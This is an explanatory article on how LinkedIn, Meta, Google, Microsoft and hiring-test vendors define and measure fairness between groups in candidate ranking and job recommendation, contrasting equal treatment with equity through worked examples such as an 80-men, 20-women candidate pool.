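# Equality and equity in the fairness frameworks of hiring and job recommendation platforms

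## What do equality and equity mean when a computer ranks job candidates?

Hiring platforms are online services that connect employers with workers, and their software largely determines who sees whom. When a recruiter looks for an accountant in Leeds, a program picks and orders the profiles that appear, and another program does the same with vacancies when an accountant there looks for work. Companies that run such software, including LinkedIn and Meta, have written rules to keep it fair to women and men and to other groups that discrimination law protects.

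Those rules rest on two ideas. Equality, or equal treatment, means judging every candidate by the same standard, regardless of group. Equity means adjusting a system or product so that groups that face or have faced barriers get a fairer outcome. Supporters of both ideas object to software that marks a woman down for being a woman. They disagree when few women appear in the search to begin with, because applying one standard to everyone then leaves few women in the results too.

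### How a search becomes a list

LinkedIn Recruiter, the search tool that LinkedIn sells to employers, is a well-documented system of this kind. LinkedIn says that 5.7 million recruiting professionals at 1.1 million companies use it. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) audited the tool from outside and used LinkedIn's publications to reconstruct how it works. Some of these publications are several years old, and the auditors warn that the live system may have changed.

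The recruiter enters criteria such as a job title, skills and a location. A retrieval step then searches hundreds of millions of profiles for matches. The matches, before any ranking, are called the candidate pool. A person whose profile lacks a skill the recruiter selected may never enter the pool, and reordering the pool later cannot add them.

A machine-learning model then scores each member of the pool by estimating how likely some outcome is. LinkedIn's score combines estimates of whether the person is qualified and whether they would respond, since a recruiter can't hire a qualified candidate who ignores messages. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018) defines an "inMail Accept" for this purpose as a candidate's favourable reply to a recruiter's message. The model learns from recorded outcomes like this, which are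 called labels.

In the last step, the program sorts the pool by score and applies further rules. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes one rule that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company. Another rule reorders the list to adjust its mix of women and men. LinkedIn introduced this rule for all Recruiter users after a trial in 2018.

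This sequence has changed more slowly than the technology. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the searches that ordinary members use to find people and jobs. The system retrieves up to 1,000 results from an index of as many as 1.3 billion entries, rescores the top 250 with a compact language model, and applies business rules last. *Mira-Embeddings-V1* (Liang, 2026) describes recruiter search at another firm, OpenJobs AI, which is also split into retrieval and reranking because recruiters can review only so many people. LinkedIn now sells an AI agent, Hiring Assistant, that runs searches from a recruiter's plain description of the job and explains its picks. A LinkedIn vice-president told Computer Weekly, in *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*, that the recruiter still makes the final decision. LinkedIn also claims that the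 agent cuts the number of profiles recruiters review by 62%, which would make the order of the results matter more.

That order already mattered a great deal because Recruiter shows 25 people per page, and recruiters start at the top and may never reach the later pages. In nearly every search that Behzad and colleagues ran in New York in spring 2025, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 names than of the whole pool, and the gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th name. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the auditors inferred gender from first names and could see only people within three connections of their own account.

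Platforms choose which jobs to show job seekers in a similar way. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes LinkedIn's job search, in which one component gathers a broad pool of vacancies and a model then scores them for the member. Position matters here too. When Borisyuk and colleagues accounted for the slot in which a vacancy would appear, their click predictions improved from 0.670 to 0.710, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

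Fairness raises different concerns in recruiter searches and job searches. A recruiter's search ranks people, and a place on the first page that goes to one candidate cannot go to another. In a job search, the same vacancy can appear in thousands of people's lists at once, and the concern is that a woman sees fewer or worse openings than a man with the same record. LinkedIn's fairness framework, set out in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), therefore applies one test to the members the system recommends and another to those who view the recommendations.

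### Eighty men and twenty women

The same paper illustrates the choice between equality and equity with an example. A recruiter searches for candidates for a job in which gender makes no difference to performance, and the search returns 80 men and 20 women. The question is whether this result is unfair because the split is far from even, or whether an even split would be unfair if women make up only 20% of the people who have the skills.

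Under a principle of equality, the list is fair if its scores are as accurate for the 20 women as for the 80 men, even if the number of women on it reproduces an imbalance in the wider world.

Under a principle of equity, the 20% figure itself needs explaining. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues name two possible causes to investigate: historical barriers that kept women from gaining the qualifications, and requirements so narrow that they shut out women who could do the job just as well. Finding either may be a reason to show more than 20% women. But doing so means treating women differently from men explicitly because of their gender, which the researchers regard as incompatible with equality.

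The way a system treats people is distinct from the outcomes that follow. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) makes this distinction for educational testing, where examiners once gave everyone the same test and now increasingly adapt it to the person. Suk argues that equity is more than different treatment, because it aims to reduce unjust gaps in outcomes, and tailoring a system to each person does not guarantee that. Similarly, a hiring platform could personalise every search and still show as few women on the first page as before.

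### Three measurements

Engineers need metrics to check a ranking against either principle. Three are common, and each can be calculated for the 80/20 pool. In the formulas below, P(A | B) is the share of people with property A among those who meet condition B, and Y = 1 means the real outcome occurred.

Predictive parity, or calibration within groups, holds when people with the same score have the same rate of the real outcome in every group.

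P( Y = 1 | score = s, woman ) = P( Y = 1 | score = s, man ), for every score s

Suppose the model gives 30 of the men and ten of the women a score of 0.3 for their likelihood of replying favourably to the recruiter. The model passes at that score if nine of those men and three of those women reply favourably.

Demographic parity holds when the system selects every group at the same rate.

P( selected | woman ) = P( selected | man )

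Suppose selection means a place on the first page, which has 20 places, as in the LinkedIn example. One in five of the 100 people is then selected, so the first page shows 16 men and four women.

The equal opportunity metric holds when the system selects qualified people at the same rate in every group. (The moral principle of equality of opportunity has a similar name and a much wider meaning.)

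P( selected | Y = 1, woman ) = P( selected | Y = 1, man ), where Y = 1 means "qualified"

Suppose 45 of the 80 men and 15 of the 20 women can actually do the job. If all 20 places go to these 60 qualified people, one in three of them gets a place. Applying that rate to both groups gives 15 men and five women.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues align predictive parity with equal treatment and demographic parity with equitable outcomes, and note that such measures conflict. This is partly because predictive parity doesn't require any particular number of women. In the example, a first page of 20 men satisfies it if the men's scores are higher and everyone's scores are accurate.

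The numbers also depend on who counts as a candidate. If the search drew on a wider population of 500 men and 500 women, demographic parity across that population would fill the 20 places with ten men and ten women. Geyik and colleagues object to demographic parity because it ignores qualifications and requires the same mix whatever the recruiter is searching for. For the equal opportunity metric, they assume for simplicity that everyone who matches the search is qualified. The 80/20 pool then again yields 16 men and four women, so the two metrics give the same result within the pool.

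Predictive parity has its own weakness, because engineers can check a score only against the outcomes the platform records. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that click and application rates combine the effects of what people were shown, what they like, and what they are qualified for. Replies to recruiters have the same problem. If women reply less often to an employer's recruiters because it has a bad reputation among women, a model that predicts replies with perfect predictive parity will rank those women lower. It will predict the replies correctly, but the ranking will still be a poor guide to who can do the work.

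The LinkedIn paper also describes predictive parity loosely. In words, it defines the criterion as equally qualified candidates getting similar scores, but its formula compares the outcomes of people with equal scores. If the outcome is rarer among women, accurate scores can satisfy the formula and still give the women who have the outcome lower scores, on average, than the men who have it.

### Three things people call equity

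"Equity" in these debates can refer to any of three interventions, which differ in what they change and how much they depart from equal treatment.

Correcting the measurement is the mildest of them. If five of the ten women with a score of 0.3 reply instead of three, the model has underrated them. Raising their scores to 0.5 moves them up the list, and a man they overtake may see this as a favour to women. But the correction holds everyone to the same standard, which the old scores did not. LinkedIn's framework classes it as equal treatment, even when engineers must use gender to make it. The boundary between equality and equity is less clear when the fault is in the search rather than the score. Requiring a particular degree when the job doesn't need it is also a bad measurement of who can do the job, but the framework discusses overly narrow requirements under equity.

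Matching the qualified pool means giving women the same share of the visible places as they have of the pool. In the example, that is 20%, or four women on each of the five pages of 20. LinkedIn's reordering step takes the 20% as given and works down the list to keep women's share close to that target at every point, which here puts at least one woman in the first five places and at least two in the first ten. Behzad and colleagues observe that candidates are then ranked by score only against others of the same gender, so a woman may appear above a man whose score is higher than hers.

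Going beyond the pool means questioning its makeup. If women are 20% of the pool because employers or colleges kept them out for decades, a list that is 20% female passes on that exclusion, and the remedy is to show more women. The pool can't determine how many more, so the target has to come from elsewhere. Geyik and colleagues, whose software accepts any target, mention a wider baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment as possible sources. Platforms can also offset a barrier without moving anyone up the list. LinkedIn's "diversity nudges" tell recruiters when women are scarce in a search and suggest additional skills or broader criteria to enlarge the pool.

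Disputes about equity often depend on which of these interventions a speaker has in mind. In a 2019 LinkedIn paper, Geyik and colleagues presented matching the qualified pool as a way to achieve equality of opportunity. In another LinkedIn paper four years later, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues classed the same method as an intervention aimed at equitable outcomes rather than as equal treatment. The first team compared the top of the list with the pool and saw equal rates, while the second looked at how the system handles individuals and saw that gender affects their rank.

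The same confusion can arise in a meeting. One manager objects that equity puts gender ahead of merit, thinking of a list that shows ten women from a pool with 20. A colleague defends equity, thinking of scores that underrate women and need correcting. They may agree about both cases. The real disagreement is over the page of 16 men and four women, which is too much intervention for someone who wants the order to follow the scores and too little for someone who thinks the pool itself is unjust.

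People outside the engineering teams understand fairness in still other ways. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) draws on interviews with a recruitment agency's staff, job seekers and people at companies. One job seeker equated fairness with impartiality, or equal treatment of all applicants. Others cared most about getting feedback and being rejected decently. The interviewee at one company took fairness to mean showing the job to as many job seekers as possible, which is closer to widening the candidate pool than to reordering it.

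The right intervention for the 80/20 list depends on why it contains only 20 women. Suk cites the professional standards for educational testing, which warn that it is often unclear whether a gap between groups reflects a real difference or a flaw in the measurement, and that it is usually some of each. If the search terms miss capable women, the terms need correcting. If few women got the training, the scores and the search may be faultless, and only action outside the candidate pool would raise the number of women. The recruiter sees the same list in both cases, and Suk adds that comparing groups can reveal a gap but not explain it, however much data one collects.

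## How does LinkedIn separate equal treatment from equity?

A ranking model can't find out why a search returns 80 men and only 20 women, so LinkedIn divides the work. In their 2023 framework, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write the division as an equation:

AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity

Equal AI treatment is the standard for the model, while product equity covers what the whole product does for groups that barriers have held back, for instance through its features or the advice it gives recruiters. The LinkedIn researchers hold the AI to equal treatment and ask for an equity strategy as well. They don't impose a trade-off between the two, though people often assume that a company gets more of one by giving up some of the other. Sakshi Jain, one of the researchers, was still presenting the framework in these terms a year later. The Molecular Foundry's *How we disentangle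 and operationalize AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2024), the notice for a talk she gave at a research laboratory, describes an approach that separates the two "without forcing a trade-off".

### Who decides what

In LinkedIn's framework, the AI is responsible for treating everyone equally, equity is a goal for the whole product, and AI engineers should not be the ones who make equity decisions.

To make such a decision for the 80/20 list, an engineer would have to judge whether past exclusion explains the 20%, how many more women the first page should show, and whether it is acceptable to move men down to make room. These questions involve history, law and company policy, and the answers differ from product to product. An engineer who builds ranking models has no special knowledge of them and no mandate to settle them for the company, but is well placed to check whether a score of 0.3 means the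 same thing for a woman as for a man.

A later LinkedIn paper, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), focuses on disparities within the "sphere of control" of the institution that runs the AI, meaning wrongful biases in its own systems. LinkedIn can fix a model that underrates women, but it cannot undo their past exclusion from courses and jobs.

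Keeping equity adjustments out of the scores also has a practical advantage, even for a company that wants to do a great deal about equity. Engineers can check a score against later outcomes only if it is purely a forecast. If someone has quietly raised scores to put more women on the first page, a score of 0.4 might mean a 40% chance of a reply or a 30% chance plus an adjustment, and nobody who uses the score later can tell which.

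### Scarce places and good service

Engineers get a default test for equal treatment, and the choice of test depends on whether the opportunities are scarce.

When places are limited, as on the first page of a recruiter's search results, LinkedIn's default fairness criterion is predictive parity, because the score determines who gets a place.

When opportunities are not scarce, as with job recommendations, LinkedIn's default is to check that the quality of service does not fall below an acceptable minimum for any group. This is safer than requiring identical quality, which a team could achieve by making the service worse for the group it serves best.

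Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the forms that LinkedIn's tests now take. For the people in a ranking, they use a Listwise Outcome Test. It looks at neighbours in the list once the real outcomes are known. If the order follows relevance alone, the person higher up should on average do at least as well as the person just below, whichever groups the two belong to. For any two groups a and b:

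LOT( a, b ) = average of ( outcome of the higher person − outcome of the lower person ), over all neighbouring pairs with a member of a directly above a member of b

Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs a man stands directly above a woman, and that 60 of the men and 80 of the women reply favourably to the recruiter. The average difference is −0.02. The model has been putting men above women who turned out to be better matches, and the ranking fails. (The real test first rescales the outcomes so that searches of different lengths are comparable.)

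For viewers of a ranking, engineers measure how close its order comes to the best possible one, with mistakes near the top counting most. The usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each item the viewer finds relevant earns 1 / log₂(position + 1) points, and the total is divided by what a perfect order would have earned. If the first and third of three jobs suit a member, the list earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. Putting both suitable jobs on top would earn 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the list scores 0.92. The test flags a problem when a group's average score falls below the overall average by more than a set margin.

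### What engineers do when a test fails

After a failed test, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues ask engineers to justify any correction by working through steps in a fixed order.

When a model underrates a group, LinkedIn's teams start by looking for the root cause. The training data may contain few examples of the group, or a signal that predicts well for men may predict badly for women, and each cause suggests a different fix. The teams then try fixes that need no demographic data, such as better signals or more training examples. They may use gender or another protected characteristic only if those fixes fail. They must test any fix for side effects before relying on it.

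LinkedIn's framework lets engineers correct a model's scores to restore equal accuracy across groups, but they may not build affirmative action into the model by favoring a group to make up for its exclusion elsewhere. For example, an engineer may raise women's scores from 0.3 to 0.5 if half of them actually reply. Raising the scores to 0.6 so that more women reach the first page would be an equity decision, which the framework leaves to the product side.

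A team may need to use gender to treat women and men equally, which seems paradoxical. The order of the steps also makes this less of a problem, since most faults should be fixable without using gender.

### The People Also Viewed case

The researchers tried the procedure on People Also Viewed, a panel on LinkedIn profiles that suggests other profiles to look at. Because the panel has few places, the default test was predictive parity. The model underrated women and failed the test, with a measured gap of 13.3%.

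Fixes that didn't use gender barely changed the gap, so the team calibrated the scores by gender as a last resort. Calibration leaves the model unchanged but replaces each raw score with the outcome rate observed among people with that score. Calibrating by gender does this separately for women and men. For example, if viewers act on 5% of the men and 6% of the women whom the model scores at 0.05, the men keep their score of 0.05 and the women's scores rise to 0.06. Those women now rank above a man with a score of 0.055 instead of below him, and the new order is more accurate.

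The correction closed the gap on recorded data. When the researchers then ran the corrected ranking for real users, viewers took 2% more actions on profiles. This would be expected if the old scores were wrong, since better predictions put more relevant people in the panel. An equity measure can't be expected to bring the same gain, because it deliberately departs from the order that the model predicts will work best.

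Being contacted more often doesn't benefit people if the contacts are unwelcome, so the team also measured how many contacts the recipients accepted, answered and reported. The researchers caution that the changes they saw may be affected by what experimenters call interference. The experiment compared viewers who got the new ranking with viewers who got the old one, but both groups could contact the same people. A woman who gets extra invitations from the first group may have less time to answer the second. If so, the old-ranking group no longer shows what would have happened without the change.

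The case is good evidence that a gender-blind model can be unfair to women by the standard of equal treatment, but it comes from a single panel and from the company that runs it. It also shares a general weakness of predictive parity, since some viewers may contact women for reasons unrelated to work, and accurate scores will predict those contacts too. The count of reported contacts is the measure most likely to detect this.

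### How LinkedIn learns who belongs to which group

All of these tests require knowing, at least roughly, who is in each group. Ordinary tests sort each member into one category, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues give gender as an example of a trait that fits them. Race and ethnicity are harder. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity through its voluntary Self-ID survey. These members differ systematically from those who did not answer, so results for them may not hold for the rest.

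The company considered several ways around this. It could have guessed members' race from the groups and causes they associate with, but that would have meant assigning a race to individuals on unreliable evidence. It could also have corrected the survey sample statistically. According to Osoba and colleagues, this reliably showed the direction of a bias but not its size, and the engineers would have had to redo it for every AI system.

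LinkedIn settled on estimating probabilities. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, comes from health research, and Meta uses it to check how it delivers ads. It combines two public tables from the 2010 US census, one showing how people with a given surname identify and one showing where each group lives:

P( group | surname, place ) = P( group | surname ) × P( place | group ) ÷ the sum of the same product over all six census groups

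In made-up examples from Badrinarayanan and colleagues, the probability of being Hispanic is 81% for a person called Diaz in one Californian ZIP code and 89% for a person called Johnson in a Puerto Rican one, where the place affects the estimate more than the name. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each racial or ethnic group, which the researchers acknowledge is probably untrue. The surname Kim, for instance, is more common among Asian Americans in Los Angeles's Koreatown than among those elsewhere.

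No one is then placed in a group. Each member counts towards every group in proportion to the probabilities:

average for a group = sum of ( member's probability × member's result ) ÷ sum of the members' probabilities

Suppose one member has a 0.8 probability of being Hispanic and a result of 0.9, and another has a 0.1 probability and a result of 0.5. Weighting each result by its probability gives a Hispanic average of (0.72 + 0.05) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.86, which is close to the first member's result because the second has little weight.

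Much of the engineering is meant to prevent anyone at LinkedIn from building a list of members by race. One team holds the probabilities, and the team that owns the product holds the scores and outcomes. They swap encrypted tables and add up the figures without decrypting each other's, and the product team sees only the totals for each group. Beforehand, a program randomly changes about one in 19 of the survey answers to a different group, so that no answer is certain to be genuine. It also lowers any probability too close to certainty. The teams delete the individual records afterwards, and members can opt out in their privacy settings.

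Badrinarayanan and colleagues also commit LinkedIn to not using a member's race estimate to change how its AI treats that member. When a test for gender fails, engineers can calibrate by group as a last resort, as they did with People Also Viewed. They can't do this for race through this system, because the estimates are deleted after each test and may not be used to adjust anyone's score. The system can reveal that a model underrates Black members, but engineers would have to fix the problem without knowing which members are Black. Fixes of that kind barely helped in the gender case.

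### What the tests have found on race

Osoba and colleagues report results for two systems in use at LinkedIn, and neither shows a statistically significant racial gap.

For one system that ranks members, the researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single historically marginalised group so that they had enough neighbouring pairs to compare it with everyone else. They found no sign that the model ranked this group too low or too high in the top six positions. Combining the groups makes the test more sensitive overall, but it could hide a gap that affects only one of the three, or gaps that cancel out.

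For the other system, which recommends jobs, the researchers kept all six census groups and measured the quality of the recommendations. The groups' scores had overlapping margins of error, which LinkedIn counts as low bias. Yet every group scored below 80% of the average for the system's whole test population. The researchers think the sample differs from that population because they had to leave out members outside the US and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. They therefore judged the system mainly by comparing the groups with each other. That is a reasonable choice, but it tests equality between groups and gives little evidence of whether each group gets the minimum quality that the framework promises.

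Overlapping margins are also a lenient test, since two groups can differ significantly even when their margins overlap a little. Two features of the method make gaps even harder to see. Members whose name and address reveal little count almost equally towards every group, which shrinks any measured difference between groups. The margins also reflect chance in sampling members but not errors in estimating their race. The encrypted calculation reproduced known answers on artificial data to within 0.0003, which shows that the arithmetic is sound but not how accurate the race estimates are.

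Outsiders cannot repeat the candidate test, because they cannot see who replied to a recruiter or was hired. Behzad and colleagues, who audited recruiter search from outside, could only record which candidates appeared and in what position. A ranking that gives a group a small share of the first page can still pass LinkedIn's test, which sets no target for shares. The auditors also repeated many searches over five days and found that candidates in some groups kept their positions less steadily than candidates in others. The Listwise Outcome Test, which compares neighbours within a list, doesn't capture this. A candidate who drops out of view on the second day is less likely to get a message from a recruiter, even if each day's list is fair.

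### What the equation leaves to product teams

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that equal treatment can preserve the status quo, for example when the scores pass every test but women are still 20% of the candidate pool. They call this a "conscious choice". Their framework leaves changes to the makeup of the list to product equity.

The framework defines how a model should treat people, gives engineers a test they can run, and prevents them from adding quotas to the scores. It doesn't specify when a barrier calls for action, how large the action should be, or who makes the final decision. Product teams have to answer those questions, and the 2023 paper left the strategy for doing so to later work.

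LinkedIn's later papers have mostly developed equal treatment rather than equity. Badrinarayanan and colleagues sketched two measurements for equity. One compares an outcome across groups, such as each group's share of senior jobs, regardless of whether the model predicted it correctly. The other estimates the chance that a pool contains at least one member of a group. If each of 25 people has a 5% probability of belonging to the group, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, and it takes 45 such people to reach 90%. Two years later, Osoba and colleagues put both measurements in an appendix. The three metrics they describe as deployed all test equal treatment, and their paper sets out no equity strategy for product teams. They also use the terms inconsistently, introducing the candidate tests as checks on equal treatment and later calling them checks on whether people are "treated equitably".

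LinkedIn has product features that pursue equity, but the best-known ones predate its 2023 framework. It began reordering recruiter search results in 2018. HR Brew's *Everything you need to know about LinkedIn's new DE&I recruiting tool* (2022) reported the launch of diversity nudges, which appear when men or women make up less than 45% of the candidates. In an interview with Fortune (2020), Guillaume Saint-Jacques, who worked on fairness at LinkedIn, criticised companies that examine only their algorithms and data and assume that a fair process is enough. He wanted them to put as much effort into the outcomes for different groups. The 2023 framework covers both equal treatment and equity, but gives precise instructions only for equal treatment.

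In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began changing their names or profile gender to male to see whether more people would read their posts. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, collected some of the results. Lucy Ferguson said that views of her posts rose by 818% in a day compared with the week before, and Rosie Taylor reported a 220% rise in the number of people she reached. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to her profile now appearing to belong to a Black man.

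These experiments were uncontrolled, so a popular post or a busy week could have produced the same jump. Jain, by then LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post in the feed. They use signals such as a member's position, industry, network and activity. She told The Washington Post, in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how a member's posts appear. Her statements are consistent with the work on People Also Viewed, which corrected the ranking of profiles in a different product.

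Hinchliffe thought the denial was probably true, but objected that if men hold more senior positions and have stronger networks, a feed that relies on position and network will favour men even if it doesn't use gender. Such a feed can still meet the framework's standard for equal treatment, because its scores may predict readers' interest equally well for women and men even when men's posts reach more people. Whether LinkedIn should do anything about that difference is a question of product equity, while Jain's reported answer concerned equal treatment.

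The distinction between the AI and the product is also less clear to users than to LinkedIn's staff. The reordering step in recruiter search runs after the model has scored everyone, so the scores stay accurate and the guardrail is still met. But a man whom this step moves from the first page to the second loses as much as if an engineer had raised women's scores directly. Someone who thinks ranking people by gender is wrong will object to both.

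The separation still makes it easier to hold LinkedIn to account. A reordering rule that is separate from the model has a target that someone chose. Engineers can switch the rule off, or compare the list before and after it to see who moved and how many expected replies the recruiter gave up. Those advantages depend on LinkedIn disclosing who sets the target and why, which it has not yet done.

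## How do Meta, Google, Microsoft and makers of hiring software draw the line?

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) described a similar division of labour at Facebook, now Meta, two years before LinkedIn published its framework. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, the first author of the LinkedIn paper, also co-wrote the Facebook one.

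Companies differ in what they measure, who decides about equity, and whether anyone may use a person's group to correct a result. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested a fairness measure on a working Google product. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2022, with rules for its own product teams that explicitly cover employment. Smaller firms that sell employers tests scoring applicants on games, questionnaires or video interviews have taken their own position.

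The Facebook and Google papers deal mainly with software that enforces rules, such as a filter that removes bullying posts, so their methods need some adapting before they can be used for hiring.

### What they measure

Bakalar and colleagues start from the cost of each kind of mistake. A recruiter can waste a message on someone unsuitable or miss someone good. If one missed candidate is as bad as c wasted messages, the recruiter does best to contact everyone whose chance of being suitable is above a cut-off:

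cut-off = 1 / ( 1 + c )

With c = 4, missing a good candidate is as bad as wasting four messages, so the cut-off is a 20% chance of being suitable. Among five people with exactly that chance, messaging all of them would on average waste four messages, and messaging none would miss one good candidate. The calculation doesn't depend on a person's group, so women and men should face the same cut-off if a mistake is equally bad whoever it affects. To check this, engineers look at people whose scores are close to the cut-off. If 20% of the men there turn out to be suitable and 30% of the women, the women have faced a higher bar. This check tests predictive parity at the scores where it affects the decision.

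Google's researchers argue that accurate scores are important but do not capture what users experience. They studied a classifier that penalises content for breaking a product's rules, and measured how often it penalised content that broke none. This happened 5.3 times as often for one unnamed group of users as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as often for another group. In hiring, the equivalent error is rejecting a qualified applicant, so Google's measure is a form of the equal opportunity metric.

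The Facebook team objects to equalising such error rates, using the example of a cancer for which missing a case is four times as bad as giving needless chemotherapy. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 20%, they miss 43% of the men who have the disease but only 22% of the women, because more of the men fall into the low-risk categories. To equalise these rates, the doctors would have to treat men whose risk doesn't justify it or withhold treatment from women whose risk does. That would make at least one group worse off and benefit neither.

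Sam Corbett-Davies, one of the Facebook researchers, had pointed out this problem in earlier work, and Beutel and colleagues designed "conditional equality" partly to deal with it. They compare error rates only among cases that human reviewers gave the same rating. In hiring, the rule would be:

P( rejected | qualified, woman, rating = a ) = P( rejected | qualified, man, rating = a ), for every rating a

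Suppose reviewers rate 36 of the 45 qualified men in the 80/20 pool as clear cases and nine as borderline, and rate six of the 15 qualified women as clear and nine as borderline. The software accepts every clear case and wrongly rejects a third of the borderline ones. It therefore rejects three of the 45 men (7%) and three of the 15 women (20%). The ordinary metric shows a threefold gap, but conditional equality shows no gap. If the reviewers rated women as borderline because they doubt women's abilities, conditional equality hides the bias it should find. Beutel and colleagues assume that their raters are unbiased and admit that this is hard to check.

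Microsoft sets different goals for different kinds of system. For quality of service, a team must set a minimum for every group, similar to LinkedIn's floor for job recommendations, and a maximum gap between groups. For systems that allocate opportunities, including jobs, the team must also choose its own limit on the difference between the rates at which groups receive those opportunities. If the first page of 20 places holds 18 of the 80 men and two of the 20 women, the rates are 22.5% and 10%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

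LinkedIn's approach may conflict with its parent company's, because a ranking can pass a test of predictive parity and still have a gap in rates that teams are supposed to reduce under Microsoft's Standard. The Standard doesn't mention LinkedIn, and teams can keep a gap if they document "justifiable factors" behind it.

Makers of screening tests also compare rates, using the four-fifths rule from US regulators. The rule flags a test when one group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The page with two women fails, since the women's 10% rate is 44% of the men's 22.5%. A page with 15 men and five women also fails, because the men's rate is then 75% of the women's. The rule pulls results towards each group's share of applicants, but does not address who applies.

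For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed 322 recruiting companies and found 18 that sold algorithmic tests of applicants. They read those vendors' websites in April 2019. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias. Seven discussed legal compliance or unequal results in their own tests, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness based it on similar outcomes across groups. The survey covers vendors' public claims, not the tests themselves, and the market has changed since. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* still cited it in 2026 to show that vendors give little evidence for their promises.

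### Who decides about equity

The Facebook cut-off depends on a judgement about how bad each mistake is, and Bakalar and colleagues don't want engineers to make that judgement alone. They separate three levels. Product leaders consider whether the product's goals are fair and whose interests come first. Policy staff turn the company's values into rules. Engineers and data labellers must then carry out those choices even-handedly. The statistical tests cover only this "implementation" level, so if they find nothing wrong and people still have reason to complain, the company should look at its rules or the product.

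A platform might decide, for instance, that wrongly removing a woman's post is worse than wrongly removing a man's. That would be an equity decision, and engineers would then check that the cut-offs for women's and men's posts differ by the intended amount. In its summary of the paper, Facebook (2021) called fairness "a process, not simply a property of a system". But the researchers left the details of that process to future work, as LinkedIn's researchers did two years later.

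Google's paper has no separate level for equity. Beutel and colleagues take the product's policy as correct and look for errors in enforcing it. But choosing what to hold constant can be an unacknowledged decision about equity. Suppose a hiring team compares women and men only within the same occupation. Software that wrongly rejected many nurses and few engineers would pass if it treated men and women alike within each occupation, even though most of the people it wrongly rejected would be women. The researchers warn of this effect in their own setting and ask practitioners to state their choice openly.

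At Microsoft, the product team decides where to draw the line after consulting a lawyer. It must choose which groups to examine, including combinations such as older women, set a limit on the gap between groups, and redesign the system to shrink that gap. It must also publish for customers any gap that remains and the "justifiable factors" behind it. The team doesn't have to ask whether past exclusion explains the gap, so these factors could include a shortage of qualified women, which an advocate of equity would want to correct.

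It is unclear who is responsible for equity in screening tests. The employer is legally responsible for its hiring decisions and usually chooses what the test should predict, such as sales, performance reviews or how long people stay. The vendor adjusts the test until it meets the regulators' benchmark, which Raghavan and colleagues think vendors do largely to spare their clients lawsuits. Equal pass rates do not fix a poor choice of what to predict. Raghavan and colleagues point out that performance reviews can be biased against minorities, and that a model trained on current employees tends to favour people who resemble them.

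### Whether a person's group may correct the result

LinkedIn's engineers may recalibrate scores by gender as a last resort, but Bakalar and colleagues argue against altering predictions to reach a fairness goal, since worse predictions hurt every group. They want engineers to trace a gap to its cause, such as missing data or a badly chosen target. They are more permissive than LinkedIn about the decisions based on those predictions, and would allow a different cut-off for one group if product and policy staff have openly decided that a mistake harms that group more.

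Google's team used group membership only while training the model. It had no choice, because few users had shared their demographics and the software couldn't know the group of the person whose content it was judging. The team added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = prediction error + λ × | correlation between score and group |

The correlation covers only content that broke no rule, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. On the team's progress measure, the first group's error rate began at 2.62 times everyone else's. Replacing the simple linear model with a small neural network cut the ratio to 1.44, and adding the penalty cut it to 1.05. Most of the gain came from a better model that used no group data, whereas fixes without group data had barely helped at LinkedIn. A smaller gap can still leave people no better off, because the penalty narrowed the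 second group's ratio to 1.11 without lowering that group's error rate.

Makers of screening tests draw the line in nearly the same place as Google, but for legal reasons. A typical vendor builds a model, compares groups' pass rates, removes the features most closely tied to gender or race if the rates differ too much, and tests again. For example, if 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the ratio is 0.7. The vendor drops a reaction-time game on which men did better, and the rates become 48% and 42%, a ratio of 0.875. The vendor uses group data to adjust the model, but the model never receives the applicant's group, so a man and a woman who play identically get identical scores.

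Deleting features is a third position, distinct from both equal accuracy and group-based reordering. It aims for similar outcomes, as an equity measure might, but uses the same formula for everyone. A more direct way to reach similar outcomes would be to rank women against women and men against men. The US Employment Service once reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery in a similar way, as percentiles within each ethnic group, until Congress banned the practice in 1991. Raghavan and colleagues note that the banned method may in theory be more accurate than deleting features, because it preserves the order within each group. Deleting a feature discards whatever it revealed about ability, for women as well as men.

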